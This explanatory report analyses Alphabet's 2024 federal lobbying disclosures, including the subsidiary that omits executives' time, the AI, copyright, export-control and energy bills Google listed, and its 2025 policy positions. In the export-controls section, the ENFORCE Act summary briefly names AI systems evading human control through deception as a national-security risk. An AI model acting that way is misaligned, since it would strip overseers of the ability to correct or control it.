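# Alphabet's 2024 federal lobbying on AI, copyright, export controls and energy

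## How the 2024 total is built and what it leaves out

Alphabet Inc. is the holding company that owns Google, Waymo (self-driving cars) and Wing (drone delivery). Google is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its lobbyists in Washington talk to members of Congress and their staff. In 2024 they worked on AI bills, copyright, chip export controls and the electricity grid, along with a long list of older issues such as privacy, tax and antitrust. Federal law requires the company to disclose how much it spends on this lobbying.

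Published totals for 2024 range from $12.1 million to $14.8 million, mostly because they include different Alphabet companies. All the totals are based on the same system of quarterly filings, and what the filings omit matters more than this difference. They do not show what Google spent on AI or which side it took on any bill. Since 2020, they have also left out the time Google's own executives spend lobbying.

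### Who has to file, and what goes in the filing

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires organisations that lobby the federal government to register with Congress and report every quarter. This duty depends on whether individuals working for the organisation count as lobbyists. A lobbyist is someone who is paid by a client or employer, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A lobbying contact is a written or spoken communication with a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive-branch official about legislation, regulation or policy.

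In 2024, a company with at least one such employee had to register once its lobbying expenses passed $14,000 in a quarter, and a lobbying firm had to register for each client that paid it more than $3,000. Those thresholds rose to $16,000 and $3,500 in January 2025. They make no difference for a company of Google's size, but the 20% test mattered a great deal.

Lobbying expenses include pay and benefits for the hours people spend lobbying, their travel and overhead, and fees to outside firms. They also include research and planning for lobbying contacts, so the cost of a policy analyst's briefing note counts if the note is meant to help a colleague lobby a senator.

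The registrant (the company or firm that files) reports all of this as one number on the quarterly LD-2 form, a "good faith estimate" to the nearest $10,000. A lobbying firm reports its income from the client, and a company lobbying for itself reports its expenses. The registrant also selects three-letter issue codes, such as CPT for copyright or ENG for energy. Under each code it lists the specific bills and subjects, the bodies its lobbyists contacted and the lobbyists' names. The form has no box for the amount spent under each code or for whether the registrant supported or opposed a bill.

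Companies may also choose among accounting methods, one using the LDA's definitions and two using the tax code's. The tax definition open to businesses includes state lobbying and appeals to the general public, so two companies with the same budget can report different totals. ProPublica, which publishes a database of the filings, warns that some organisations include spending that does not belong in them, such as state lobbying.

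Google's registrant is Google Client Services LLC, a subsidiary that has employed its in-house federal lobbyists since 2020. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2024) for the third quarter, which the head of its Washington office signed on 21 October, is representative. It lists the same seven lobbyists under all 19 issue codes, and names only the House and the Senate as bodies contacted. Google therefore reported that its in-house team contacted no federal agency that quarter, even on export controls, which the Commerce Department administers.

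### Three totals for one year

Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) gives the lowest published figure, $12.1 million for Google for the year, with $3.1 million of that in the fourth quarter. Tech Transparency Project's *Google 'Shell Game' Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View*, an investigation from August 2025, gives $12.3 million. Minkin's *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums* (2025), written for the political reform group Issue One, reports $14.8 million for Alphabet rather than Google.

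Statista's *Federal lobbying expenses of Google* (2024) lists $3.08 million for the first quarter and $2.96 million for the second (the accompanying text gives $2.92 million). Subtracting those amounts and the fourth-quarter figure from Axios' annual total leaves about $3.0 million for the third quarter, though rounding could shift that by up to $100,000 either way. The estimate is consistent with Axios (2024), which placed Google among the top three spenders that quarter, above Oracle's $2.8 million.

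Waymo and Google file separate lobbying reports from the same floor of a Washington building. The filings tracker Legilist lists all four amounts Waymo reported for 2024.

| 2024 | Google Client Services | Waymo | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $3.08m | $0.38m | $3.46m |
| Second quarter | $2.96m | $0.46m | $3.42m |
| Third quarter | about $3.0m (by subtraction) | $0.42m | about $3.4m |
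| Fourth quarter | $3.1m | $0.48m | about $3.6m |
| Year | $12.1m | $1.74m | about $13.8m |

So Waymo explains roughly two thirds of the distance between Google's total and Alphabet's. About $1 million remains, or about $0.8 million if one starts from the Tech Transparency Project's figure. (The $0.2 million between the two Google totals is too large to be rounding. Axios was writing within days of the filing deadline, and later corrections to the reports may account for it.)

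Minkin puts Alphabet's fourth-quarter lobbying spending at $3.7 million, only about $0.1 million more than Google and Waymo spent together. Most of the unexplained remainder must therefore come from the first three quarters.

Part of the gap may come from Google Public Sector, the unit that sells cloud services to government. The Roosevelt Group (2024), an outside lobbying firm, reported $80,000 of income from that unit in the second quarter. If the firm earned the same amount every quarter, the $320,000 total would cover about a third of the gap. Wing may also account for some of it, as may other outside firms working for Alphabet companies that file no in-house report. Minkin does not list which affiliates her figure includes, so the source of the last million is uncertain. Her totals for Meta and Microsoft are also higher than Axios', which suggests a general difference in method rather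 than something specific to Alphabet.

Adding up every filing that has Google's name on it is the wrong way to close the gap, because it counts payments to outside firms twice. If Google Client Services pays an outside firm $50,000 in a quarter, the firm reports $50,000 of income on its own LD-2. Google Client Services also includes that $50,000 in the expenses on its LD-2, because congressional guidance tells companies to include what they pay outside firms, whether or not those firms report separately. This overlap is common. Jeffries Strategies reported lobbying for Google Client Services in the first quarter of 2024, according to ProPublica, and Off Hill Strategies' *Lobbying Report* (2025) lists the same client a year later. It is less clear whether Roosevelt's $80,000 would be counted twice, because its client is a different Alphabet unit and the filing doesn't show whether Google Client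 Services absorbed the cost.

Totals labeled "Alphabet" do not all cover the same companies. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg figure of $13.10 million for "Alphabet" in 2025. Google Client Services alone reported $3.17 million for the second quarter of that year (Quiver Quantitative, 2025) and $3.35 million for the fourth (Quiver Quantitative). Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gives $3.6 million for the third. If Bloomberg's total also included Waymo's $2.22 million, Google would have spent less than $0.8 million in the first quarter, and it has not reported a quarter that low since before 2010. Bloomberg's total therefore almost certainly covers only Google, while Issue One's covers the wider group.

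### The executives' missing time

The Tech Transparency Project's main finding is that none of these totals include the value of senior executives' lobbying. Until 2020, Google registered in its own name and included that value in its reports, as most companies do. In early 2020 it moved its in-house lobbyists into a subsidiary, Google Client Services. Nobody left at the parent company spent 20% of their time lobbying, so Google reasoned that the parent no longer had to register. The executives did not work for the subsidiary, so it did not have to report their time either. The project attributes this account to unnamed current and former Google employees.

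Google disclosed $2.74 million for the last quarter of 2019. The subsidiary's first report, for the first quarter of 2020, disclosed $1.8 million, 34% less. As for motive, Bloomberg Law's *Google Finds Workaround for Lobbying Rules That Omits Big Bosses* (2025) reported that by the end of 2018 Google's leaders were tired of press coverage that ranked the company first in lobbying.

Google declined to say how much lobbying spending the arrangement leaves out of its reports. The Tech Transparency Project used Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as an example. Under congressional guidance, a registered company reports the share of an executive's pay that matches the time spent lobbying, and lobbying lawyers told the project that pay includes stock awards. Google reported Pichai's 2022 compensation as nearly $226 million. One week of that is about $4.3 million, more than Google's reported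 lobbying spending in any quarter of 2024.

The $4.3 million figure for a week of Pichai's time is calculated correctly, but it uses his pay from 2022, an unusually high year. About $218 million of that pay was a stock award that Alphabet grants him every three years. Spreading the award over three years gives around $1.5 million a week. In 2021, when he received no such award, his compensation was about $6.3 million, or around $120,000 a week. The week is also hypothetical, since the project does not claim to know how many days Pichai spent lobbying. His time is relevant to AI policy, as he attended a forum on AI on Capitol Hill in September 2023, but the $4.3 million is best read as a ceiling on what a week of it was worth.

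The subsidiary also explains less of Google's overall decline than the project's framing implies. Reported spending fell by $13.7 million between 2018 and 2020, and $9.4 million of that fall came in 2019, before the subsidiary existed. Google dropped 12 outside firms that year, but their fees had totaled only $1.8 million in 2018, so other spending must have fallen too. Even if the subsidiary accounted for the entire 2020 drop of $4.3 million, it would explain less than a third of the total decline, and the pandemic, which emptied Washington's offices that year, may also have contributed to the drop.

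William Luneburg, a University of Pittsburgh law professor who co-edited the American Bar Association's lobbying manual, told the project that the arrangement is "a shell game that the Act doesn't permit". He argued that Google directs the subsidiary, which lobbies only on issues that affect Google, so the two should file a consolidated report covering the employees of both. He also objected that the subsidiary names itself as its client when the lobbying is for Google.

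Google called the subsidiary "a technical change" in line with how other companies report, and said it complies fully with the law. It attributed the lower numbers to several causes, including a reorganisation of its government affairs staff and the pandemic. The comparison with other companies looks weak. Lobbying lawyers knew of a handful of companies with similar subsidiaries, but none that had used one to take executives out of the count. The Tech Transparency Project checked several companies that had switched to a "services" entity and found no significant drop in spending afterwards at any of them. Luneburg's reading is one expert's opinion, though, and no ruling has tested it.

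### Money that goes by other routes

Lobbying by trade associations is the most obvious other omission. NetChoice, of which Alphabet is a member, spent $677,500 on federal lobbying in 2024, by Minkin's count, and reported it under its own name. An LD-2 has no line for dues, so a reader cannot tell how much of NetChoice's budget came from Google, or whether Google's own estimate already includes any of that money.

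State lobbying spending can be far larger than federal. CalMatters (2024) found in Google's California disclosures that the company paid $7 million to the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, in the third quarter of 2024 alone, and another $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. The payments were a response to state bills that would have made large platforms help pay for journalism. Together they were more than three times what Google reported for federal lobbying in the same three months.

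The LDA also exempts some direct dealings with the federal government. Testimony to a congressional committee and written comments answering an agency's public request for views are not lobbying contacts. When Google answers such a request with twenty pages on AI and copyright, it need not report the staff time in any LD-2. Separate filings cover political donations, including the $1 million that Google gave to President Trump's inaugural committee.

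### Why nobody can measure the AI share

We cannot tell how much of the $12 million went on AI, and Google's report of 21 October 2024 shows why.

Five of the 19 codes contain the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence": copyright (CPT), consumer safety (CSP), education (EDU), health (HCR) and science (SCI). If Google had spent equally on every code, AI's share would be 5/19, or 26%, which is $790,000 of a quarterly total of about $3.0 million. But export controls on AI chips appear under foreign relations and trade, and the power lines that data centres need appear under energy. Adding those three codes raises the share to 8/19, or 42%, and the estimate to $1.26 million, a 60% increase that comes only from counting more codes.

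Counting the report's entries instead of its codes gives a third estimate. Of about 155 entries, 26 name AI, which is 17%, or around $500,000.

All three figures assume that each code or each line took the same effort, which nobody outside Google can check. Equal division gives the budget code (BUD), which lists a single spending bill, the same weight as the science code, which has 30 entries. The share of entries that name AI also varies widely among the five AI codes. Under science, 18 of the 30 entries name it, compared with three of 27 under consumer safety, where most of the list concerns privacy and children's safety online. Searching for the word "AI" also misses relevant bills, such as those on sexual deepfakes under the law enforcement code (LAW). Including energy overcounts AI lobbying, because Google would want new transmission lines for its ordinary data centres too.

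The lobbyists' names don't show how much work went into each issue, since the same few people cover nearly everything. The report would look the same whether one of them spent half the quarter on a single AI bill or divided the time evenly among all 155 entries.

Lobbying filings don't divide spending by issue, so any total for AI depends on a rule for assigning money to it. Congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker, uses the 5/19 method, dividing each filing's amount evenly among its issues. Bloomberg Government calculated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Google among the leading spenders. The Roosevelt Group's $80,000 needs no allocation because its only entry was Defense Department cloud services, but Google's in-house reports cover multiple subjects.

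### From the 2018 peak to 2026

The annual totals below are for Google alone, without Waymo or other affiliates. The figures up to 2023 are sums of Statista's quarterly amounts, and they match the Tech Transparency Project's totals for the years it reports.

| Year | Google's reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $21.2m |
| 2019 | $11.8m |
| 2020 | $7.5m |
| 2021 | $9.5m |
| 2022 | $10.9m |
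| 2023 | $12.0m |
| 2024 | $12.1m or $12.3m |
| 2025 | $13.1m |
| 2026, first half | $6.4m |

The 2018 and 2019 totals include executives' time and the later ones do not, so the recovery since 2020 is probably somewhat stronger than it looks. The table reliably shows that 2024 was an unremarkable year for Google's spending, which rose by 1% or 2% over 2023. AI bills were multiplying in Congress at the time, and the lobbyists' list of subjects grew much faster than their budget.

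Google Client Services spent $2.86 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative (2026), and Google spent $3.57 million in the second, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) says Alphabet as a whole reported $5.3 million for the second quarter and paid for 111 lobbyists. The gap between the Google and Alphabet totals has therefore widened to $1.7 million in a single quarter, compared with roughly $2.7 million for all of 2024. This is partly because Waymo is spending more. It spent $930,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than double what it spent in the same quarter of 2024.

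Third-quarter reports followed in October 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta's $5.9 million was the largest total of any Big Tech company, so Google's was lower. Google's $3.57 million in the second quarter was more than it had reported in any quarter from 2019 to 2024, but well below the $4.9 million to $5.8 million it disclosed each quarter in 2018.

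## AI bills and copyright: what Google lobbied on and what it asked for

Google's list of AI bills grew quickly during 2024. Its second-quarter report, signed on 22 July, has 18 entries under the science code. Its third-quarter report has 30, and nine of the 12 additions are bills with AI in their titles.

Most of the new entries come from two committee agendas. The Senate Commerce Committee voted on a batch of AI bills on 31 July 2024, and the House Science Committee voted on another on 11 September. A bill's presence on the list is therefore better evidence of what Congress was working on than of what Google cared about. The third-quarter report also still lists a stopgap spending bill and a defence bill that had both become law in 2023.

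The ten bills below cover federal testing, research, liability and deepfakes.

| Bill on Google's 2024 list | What it would have done | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Put the federal AI testing institute into law | Lapsed; absent from Google's July 2026 report |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Create a similar body (House bill) | Lapsed; absent from Google's July 2026 report |
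| TEST AI Act | Set up federal facilities for testing AI | Returned as S. 1633 |
| VET AI Act | Write voluntary guidelines for outside audits | On Google's 2026 science list without a number |
| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers shared computing power and data | Returned as H.R. 2385 |
| NSF AI Education Act | Fund AI scholarships and training | Returned as S. 3957 and H.R. 5351 |
| No Section 230 for AI Act | Remove a legal shield from generative AI | Lapsed; absent from Google's July 2026 report |
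| Take It Down Act | Make platforms remove sexual deepfakes | Became law in May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Let victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Passed the Senate in July 2024 and again in January 2026 |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates | Returned as H.R. 5272 |

None of the ten bills passed before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so they all lapsed and their sponsors had to start again. Each Congress reuses the old bill numbers, so the same number can refer to different bills. S. 2714 was the CREATE AI Act in 2024, but in Google's July 2026 report it is the Children Harmed by AI Technology Act. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse too.

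### What Google told the White House in March 2025

Google set out its views on AI policy in 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's planned AI strategy. Google's 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated 13 March, mentions none of the ten bills.

Google's response is good evidence of what the company wanted in early 2025 but weaker evidence of what it wanted in 2024. A new president had taken office in between, and Google was writing for an administration that wanted less AI regulation. In the response, Google complains that AI policymaking had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". Its lobbyists may have made a different argument to Senate Democrats in the summer of 2024.

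Google asked the government to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. It gave the example of autocorrect, which does not carry the risks of a healthcare tool in an emergency room. It said new rules should build on the ones each sector already has, and the government should intervene directly "only where demonstrably necessary". It also said governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of the underlying models.

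In its response, Google also asked for a federal law that would preempt, or displace, state laws affecting frontier models. It argued that differing state rules would slow development and that frontier AI is a federal matter. The lobbying reports for the second and third quarters of 2024 don't list preemption of state AI laws, but both list the American Privacy Rights Act, which would have overridden most state privacy laws.

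The federal testing that Google proposed for frontier models was voluntary. If Congress had also granted Google's request to displace the state laws, and put nothing binding in their place, a company building a frontier model would have had few legal duties specific to that work. Google did call for a "unified national framework" focused on national security, but the main duty it accepts for developers in the response is to give documentation to the businesses that deploy their models.

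In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that *Generative Influence* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on federal lawsuits and conditions on federal funding.

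### Testing and standards

The Future of AI Innovation Act was the most important of the testing bills. In late 2023 the Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to test advanced models and write guidance. No statute established the institute, so a later president could close it. The bill would have written the institute into law and required it to develop voluntary standards with industry, but would not have given it the power to stop a company from releasing a model. The House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act covered similar ground.

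In its 2025 response, Google supported much of the substance of these bills. It asked the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations for major AI risks, write security guidelines, research safety benchmarks and help build a private evaluation industry. That last request is close to the purpose of the VET AI Act.

In its response, Google also proposed that each developer work with its "home government" on tests of capabilities that matter for national security, and that other countries accept the results. Google called this "test once, run everywhere". It would save a company selling the same model in dozens of countries a lot of duplicated testing, but only if the United States has a testing body that other governments trust.

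Google probably favoured the voluntary testing bills, or at least did not mind them, but this is an inference from a later document, and the 2024 reports cannot confirm it. The institute outlasted the bills, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

### Research and training

University researchers often cannot afford the computing power they need for AI research. The CREATE AI Act would have given them a shared national pool of computing, data and software. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, started a pilot version of the pool in January 2024, and Google was among the companies that joined.

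In its response, Google similarly asked the government to make computing power, good datasets and advanced models "widely available to scientists and institutions". Google sells cloud computing, so a federal programme that buys computing for universities could bring it customers.

The NSF AI Education Act would have paid for scholarships and training in AI. Google's response supports investment in school science education and in retraining workers, but does not name the bill. Bills of this kind have since become a large part of Google's list. Google's report for the last quarter of 2025 has six entries under the labour code, and its report for the second quarter of 2026 has 29. Nearly all the new entries concern jobs, skills or education.

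### Liability

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most lawsuits over content that other people provide. If a user posts a defamatory video on YouTube, the victim can sue the user but usually not YouTube. The law's protection is less certain for a chatbot's answer, because the company's own model generates it.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted to settle the question with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (Google's reports drop the word "Immunity"). It would have removed Section 230's protection from claims over conduct that involved using or providing generative AI. This broad wording could have covered a chatbot's false statement about a real person and, arguably, an ordinary post that a user had written with an AI tool. Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote in December 2023, and Senator Ted Cruz objected.

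The lobbying reports alone do not show which side Google took, and its 2025 response does not mention Section 230. In that response, Google argued more generally that the company with the most control over a step should be liable for that step. It said that a developer often cannot see how a customer is using its model and should not be responsible for misuse by customers or end users.

This argument protects Google when it sells models to other businesses, but much less when it runs a product itself, such as its Gemini chatbot, because Google is then both the developer and the deployer. A bill that exposed AI providers to lawsuits over their products' output would have harmed Google's interests in both roles, so it seems likely that Google opposed it, but the evidence is indirect.

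### Deepfakes and elections

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without that person's consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Google listed the bill twice in the third quarter of 2024, under science and law enforcement. The bill lapsed that winter, returned in January 2025 and became law on 19 May. Platforms then had a year to set up their removal systems.

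Google still listed the act in July 2026, more than a year after President Trump signed it. Its lobbyists may have been discussing how the removal rules work in practice, since the deadline fell in that quarter, or the entry may have been carried over from an earlier filing.

The DEFIANCE Act instead gives victims a right to sue the people who make or share sexual deepfakes. Google listed it in its reports for the second and third quarters of 2024 (misspelling it in the second-quarter report), but not in those for the first and last quarters of 2025 or the second quarter of 2026. Google's entries on these two bills do not show whether it backed them.

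Google listed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act and a companion, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, which would have required disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI. Since November 2023, Google had already required election advertisers on its own platforms to label synthetic content, so a disclaimer law would have changed little for it. In September 2024, Google (2024) described its election protections to senators, including a team that tracks more than 270 government-backed attacker groups, but this description was not a position on either bill.

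The 2025 response comes closer to the subject, backing voluntary industry standards for marking AI-generated media, including Google's own watermarking system, SynthID. It also conceded that "motivated actors" can strip the marks out, which is a reason to doubt that labels alone would stop election deepfakes, whether a company or Congress requires them.

### Digital replicas and disclosure of training data

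Google's third-quarter 2024 report lists "Generative AI and copyright" under the copyright code, without naming a bill. The phrase could refer to training data, who owns a model's output, or both. According to ProPublica, Jeffries Strategies first listed it for Google in the third quarter of 2023. The US Copyright Office opened its inquiry into AI that same quarter.

The same code lists the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act. A digital replica is a computer-generated imitation of a real person's voice or likeness, such as a living singer's cloned voice in a song. Representative Darrell Issa's bill would have addressed digital replicas through trademark law, which already bars false endorsements.

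The better-known bill on the subject is the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a new federal right to control replicas of their voice and likeness. Its sponsors introduced it on 31 July 2024, but Google's report for that quarter lists only Issa's bill. The second- and third-quarter reports also don't list the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Adam Schiff introduced in the House in April 2024. That bill would have required developers to tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they had trained on.

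Both bills appear in Google's report for the first quarter of 2025, signed on 21 April, so Google added them to its list between October 2024 and March 2025. The report lists the disclosure bill as a Senate bill without a number, probably because Schiff had moved to the Senate by then. Both were still on the list in July 2026, along with Issa's bill.

Google's YouTube endorsed the NO FAKES bill when its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, though this does not show what Google thought of the 2024 version. By 2025 the text suited a company like Google fairly well. It protected platforms that remove replicas after receiving notice, and it made toolmakers liable only for products designed or marketed mainly for making unauthorised replicas, which would usually exclude general-purpose models.

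Google's 2025 response suggests that it would probably not welcome the disclosure requirement in Schiff's bill. Google argued that model cards (short public documents describing a model) and technical reports were already normal in the industry. It asked the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or let competitors copy a product. It is debatable whether a list of training works would do either.

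The response is clearer on patents, which share a lobbying disclosure code with copyright. Google asked the government to preserve inter partes review, a procedure for challenging a patent at the Patent Office, and cited a study that put the office's error rate for software-related patents at nearly 40%. The PREVAIL Act, which Google listed in its disclosure for the third quarter of 2024, would have made those challenges harder, so Google presumably opposed it.

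### The argument over training data

Training a large model involves copying enormous amounts of text and images, much of it under copyright. US law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

In October 2023, Google told the Copyright Office that training AI is like reading a book and learning the facts and ideas in it, which copyright does not protect. Google argued that a computer has to make copies to learn, but that this technical detail should not make a lawful activity unlawful. Google had won a similar argument in 2015, when a federal appeals court held that scanning millions of books to make them searchable was fair use.

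In its March 2025 response, Google made the same case more briefly and added that fair use and "text-and-data mining exceptions" let developers train on publicly available material without "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with data owners. SiliconANGLE's *Google submits AI policy suggestions to the White House* (2025) called copyright the most notable of the legislative subjects Google raised.

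Text-and-data mining means using software to find patterns in large collections of material. The European Union and Japan have specific copyright exceptions for it, and the EU's lets owners opt out of commercial mining. US law has no general exception for it, so the request depends on fair use there. Google did not ask Congress to write a new exception. In its blog post about the response, Google refers to preserving access to data for "fair learning", a milder term for unlicensed copying that does not appear in the copyright statute.

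Google's argument is weakest where it claims in passing that training does not significantly affect rightsholders. This claim concerns the fourth fair use factor, which rightsholders dispute most, and Google offers no evidence for it in the response.

Within days, more than 400 people from film, music and other arts signed a letter to the White House objecting to the Google and OpenAI submissions. They mainly argued that these companies are rich enough to pay for what they use, as others do. Rightsholders also argue that a model trained on their work can produce substitutes for it, and that free copying destroys a licensing market that would otherwise grow. Google's deal with Reddit gives that last point some support. In early 2024, Google agreed to pay Reddit, reportedly about $60 million a year, for access to users' posts, so negotiation is at least possible for a large source. Google's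 argument is stronger for works by millions of individual authors, because negotiating with them all would be much harder.

The Copyright Office's draft report of May 2025 concluded that some AI training is fair use and some is not, depending on the facts. The office considered research uses likely to qualify, but thought commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce material that competes with them was unlikely to, especially if the developer had obtained the works illegally. These conclusions do not bind the courts. The office also advised letting the licensing market develop before the government intervened.

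The first rulings also differ on whether training is fair use. In February 2025 a judge rejected fair use for a legal research tool that had trained on a competitor's material, though the tool was not generative. In June, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had shown too little evidence of market harm. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because large numbers of AI-generated books could shrink the market for human-written ones.

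These decisions support Google on the purpose of training but leave it vulnerable on the market effect. They also expose a gap in its wording, because "publicly available" can describe both a pirated book on an open website and a newspaper's home page, and Alsup's ruling treated the source of a copy as crucial. By the end of 2025, no appeals court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use, and no judge had ruled on the question in the case that authors and illustrators had brought against Google in California.

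## Export controls and electricity: what Google lobbied on and what it asked for

Google's October 2024 report lists two export bills. The ENFORCE Act concerned sending AI models abroad, and the Remote Access Security Act concerned foreigners renting American chips over the internet. Google had a direct interest in both because it builds frontier models and rents out computing power through Google Cloud. The report's energy entries are about power lines, which Google needs for the data centres that both businesses use.

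### Licences for AI models

The *ENFORCE Act*, a 2024 bill in Congress, would have let the president require US companies to get a Commerce Department licence before exporting a "covered" AI system, including model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so sending the weights abroad amounts to exporting the model.

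The bill covered systems that could pose a serious risk to national security, for example by making it much easier to build chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control through deception. A system would have been covered even if safeguards stopped ordinary users from reaching such a capability. The Commerce Department would have had a year to replace this interim definition with a permanent one.

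The licensing power also covered items that ordinary export law does not control. These could have included models whose weights anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma series, although the 2024 versions were probably too weak to qualify.

In its *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), the House Foreign Affairs Committee argued that the bill only expanded the government's authority, so officials could design controls that did not needlessly harm American innovation. For developers, this flexibility was also the problem, because nobody could have known which models needed a licence until Commerce wrote the rules. The committee approved the bill 43 to 3 in May 2024, but the full House never voted on it. It lapsed in January 2025, and Google's report for the last quarter of that year doesn't list it.

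### How an export law could reach a cloud company

US export law regulates sending an item abroad, sending it between foreign countries, and transferring it within one. Renting out a computer doesn't fit any of these easily.

Suppose an American cloud company installs advanced Nvidia chips in a data centre in Malaysia. Shipping the chips there is an export and may need a licence. A Chinese company then rents the chips, and its engineers in Shanghai use them remotely to train a model, which they download. The rental generally needs no licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If the data centre were in Virginia, installing the chips would not be an export either.

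The Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can regulate, according to the text the House debated in January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Commerce would first have to determine that foreign use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would then write a rule and keep two congressional committees informed, but it would not need their approval. Under such a rule, the cloud company in Malaysia could need a licence before its Chinese customer logged in. The bill's penalties apply to providing access as well as using it, so the company could be liable without shipping anything.

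The bill would not itself ban any rental, but its definition of remote access includes access on a "negligent" basis. It leaves the standard of intent for criminal cases unchanged. The definition could matter a lot to a company with many customers, because a provider might have to find out whether a small Singapore firm renting its chips was really acting for someone in China. For Google, the cost of these checks could well exceed the value of any Chinese business it lost.

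Supporters think the current gap defeats the purpose of controlling chips. Representative Bill Huizenga argued in the Congressional Record that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Representative Michael Baumgartner listed the uses he feared, including biometric surveillance, offensive hacking and training models that help build weapons of mass destruction. FDD Action, an advocacy group, also calls cloud access a dangerous loophole in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

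This argument is strong, because training a model requires the use of chips rather than their ownership.

The 2024 version passed the House, but the Senate never voted on it, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The House passed the new version 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee.

### What Google meant by "balanced" controls

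Google's reports don't show which side it took on either bill. In its March 2025 response to the White House, Google asked for "balanced" export controls that protect national security while preserving "legitimate market access for U.S. businesses". It also asked for more funding for BIS, faster licensing, AI tools to catch smugglers, and more work with other governments on enforcement.

Google criticised only one export measure by name, the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies faced few limits, China and other arms-embargoed countries faced the strictest ones, and most of the world fell in between, with caps on advanced chips. A large American cloud company could get general approval to build abroad only if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United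 States and no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group.

Google said such rules put "disproportionate burdens" on US cloud providers. The requirement to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States did apply only to American companies. But the general approval also let those companies operate in the middle group of countries, an option many foreign competitors lacked, so it is debatable whether the rule hurt them overall.

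The complaint also doesn't fit the Remote Access Security Act well, because that bill covers any item under US export jurisdiction. A foreign cloud company renting out Nvidia chips would face the same rule as Google, though the rule would be harder to enforce against a foreign company.

Google planned to send the Commerce Department a detailed analysis of the diffusion rule by 15 May 2025. Two days before that deadline, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Google got the result it wanted, but Nvidia and others had also objected, and the new administration had its own reasons for rescinding the rule. In the January 2026 debate, Representative Gabe Amo complained that President Trump had not replaced the rule with a new framework.

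### Chip tracking and the 2026 defence bill

By the last quarter of 2025, Google was listing two more chip bills alongside the Remote Access Security Act. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Google buys Nvidia chips for its cloud, so it might have benefited, but it stated no position in its report. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia successfully lobbied to keep the measure out of that year's defence bill.

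The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips abroad, such as location checks or periodic audits. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that an audit on a predictable date gives the company time to move incriminating items off-site. The requirement would cover chips sent to any foreign country, so Google might have to verify the location of hardware in its own overseas data centres.

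This bill now has a good chance of becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill along with two others. One of those, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that the act also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, so a restriction like the one in the Remote Access Security Act may pass as part of a different bill. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text.

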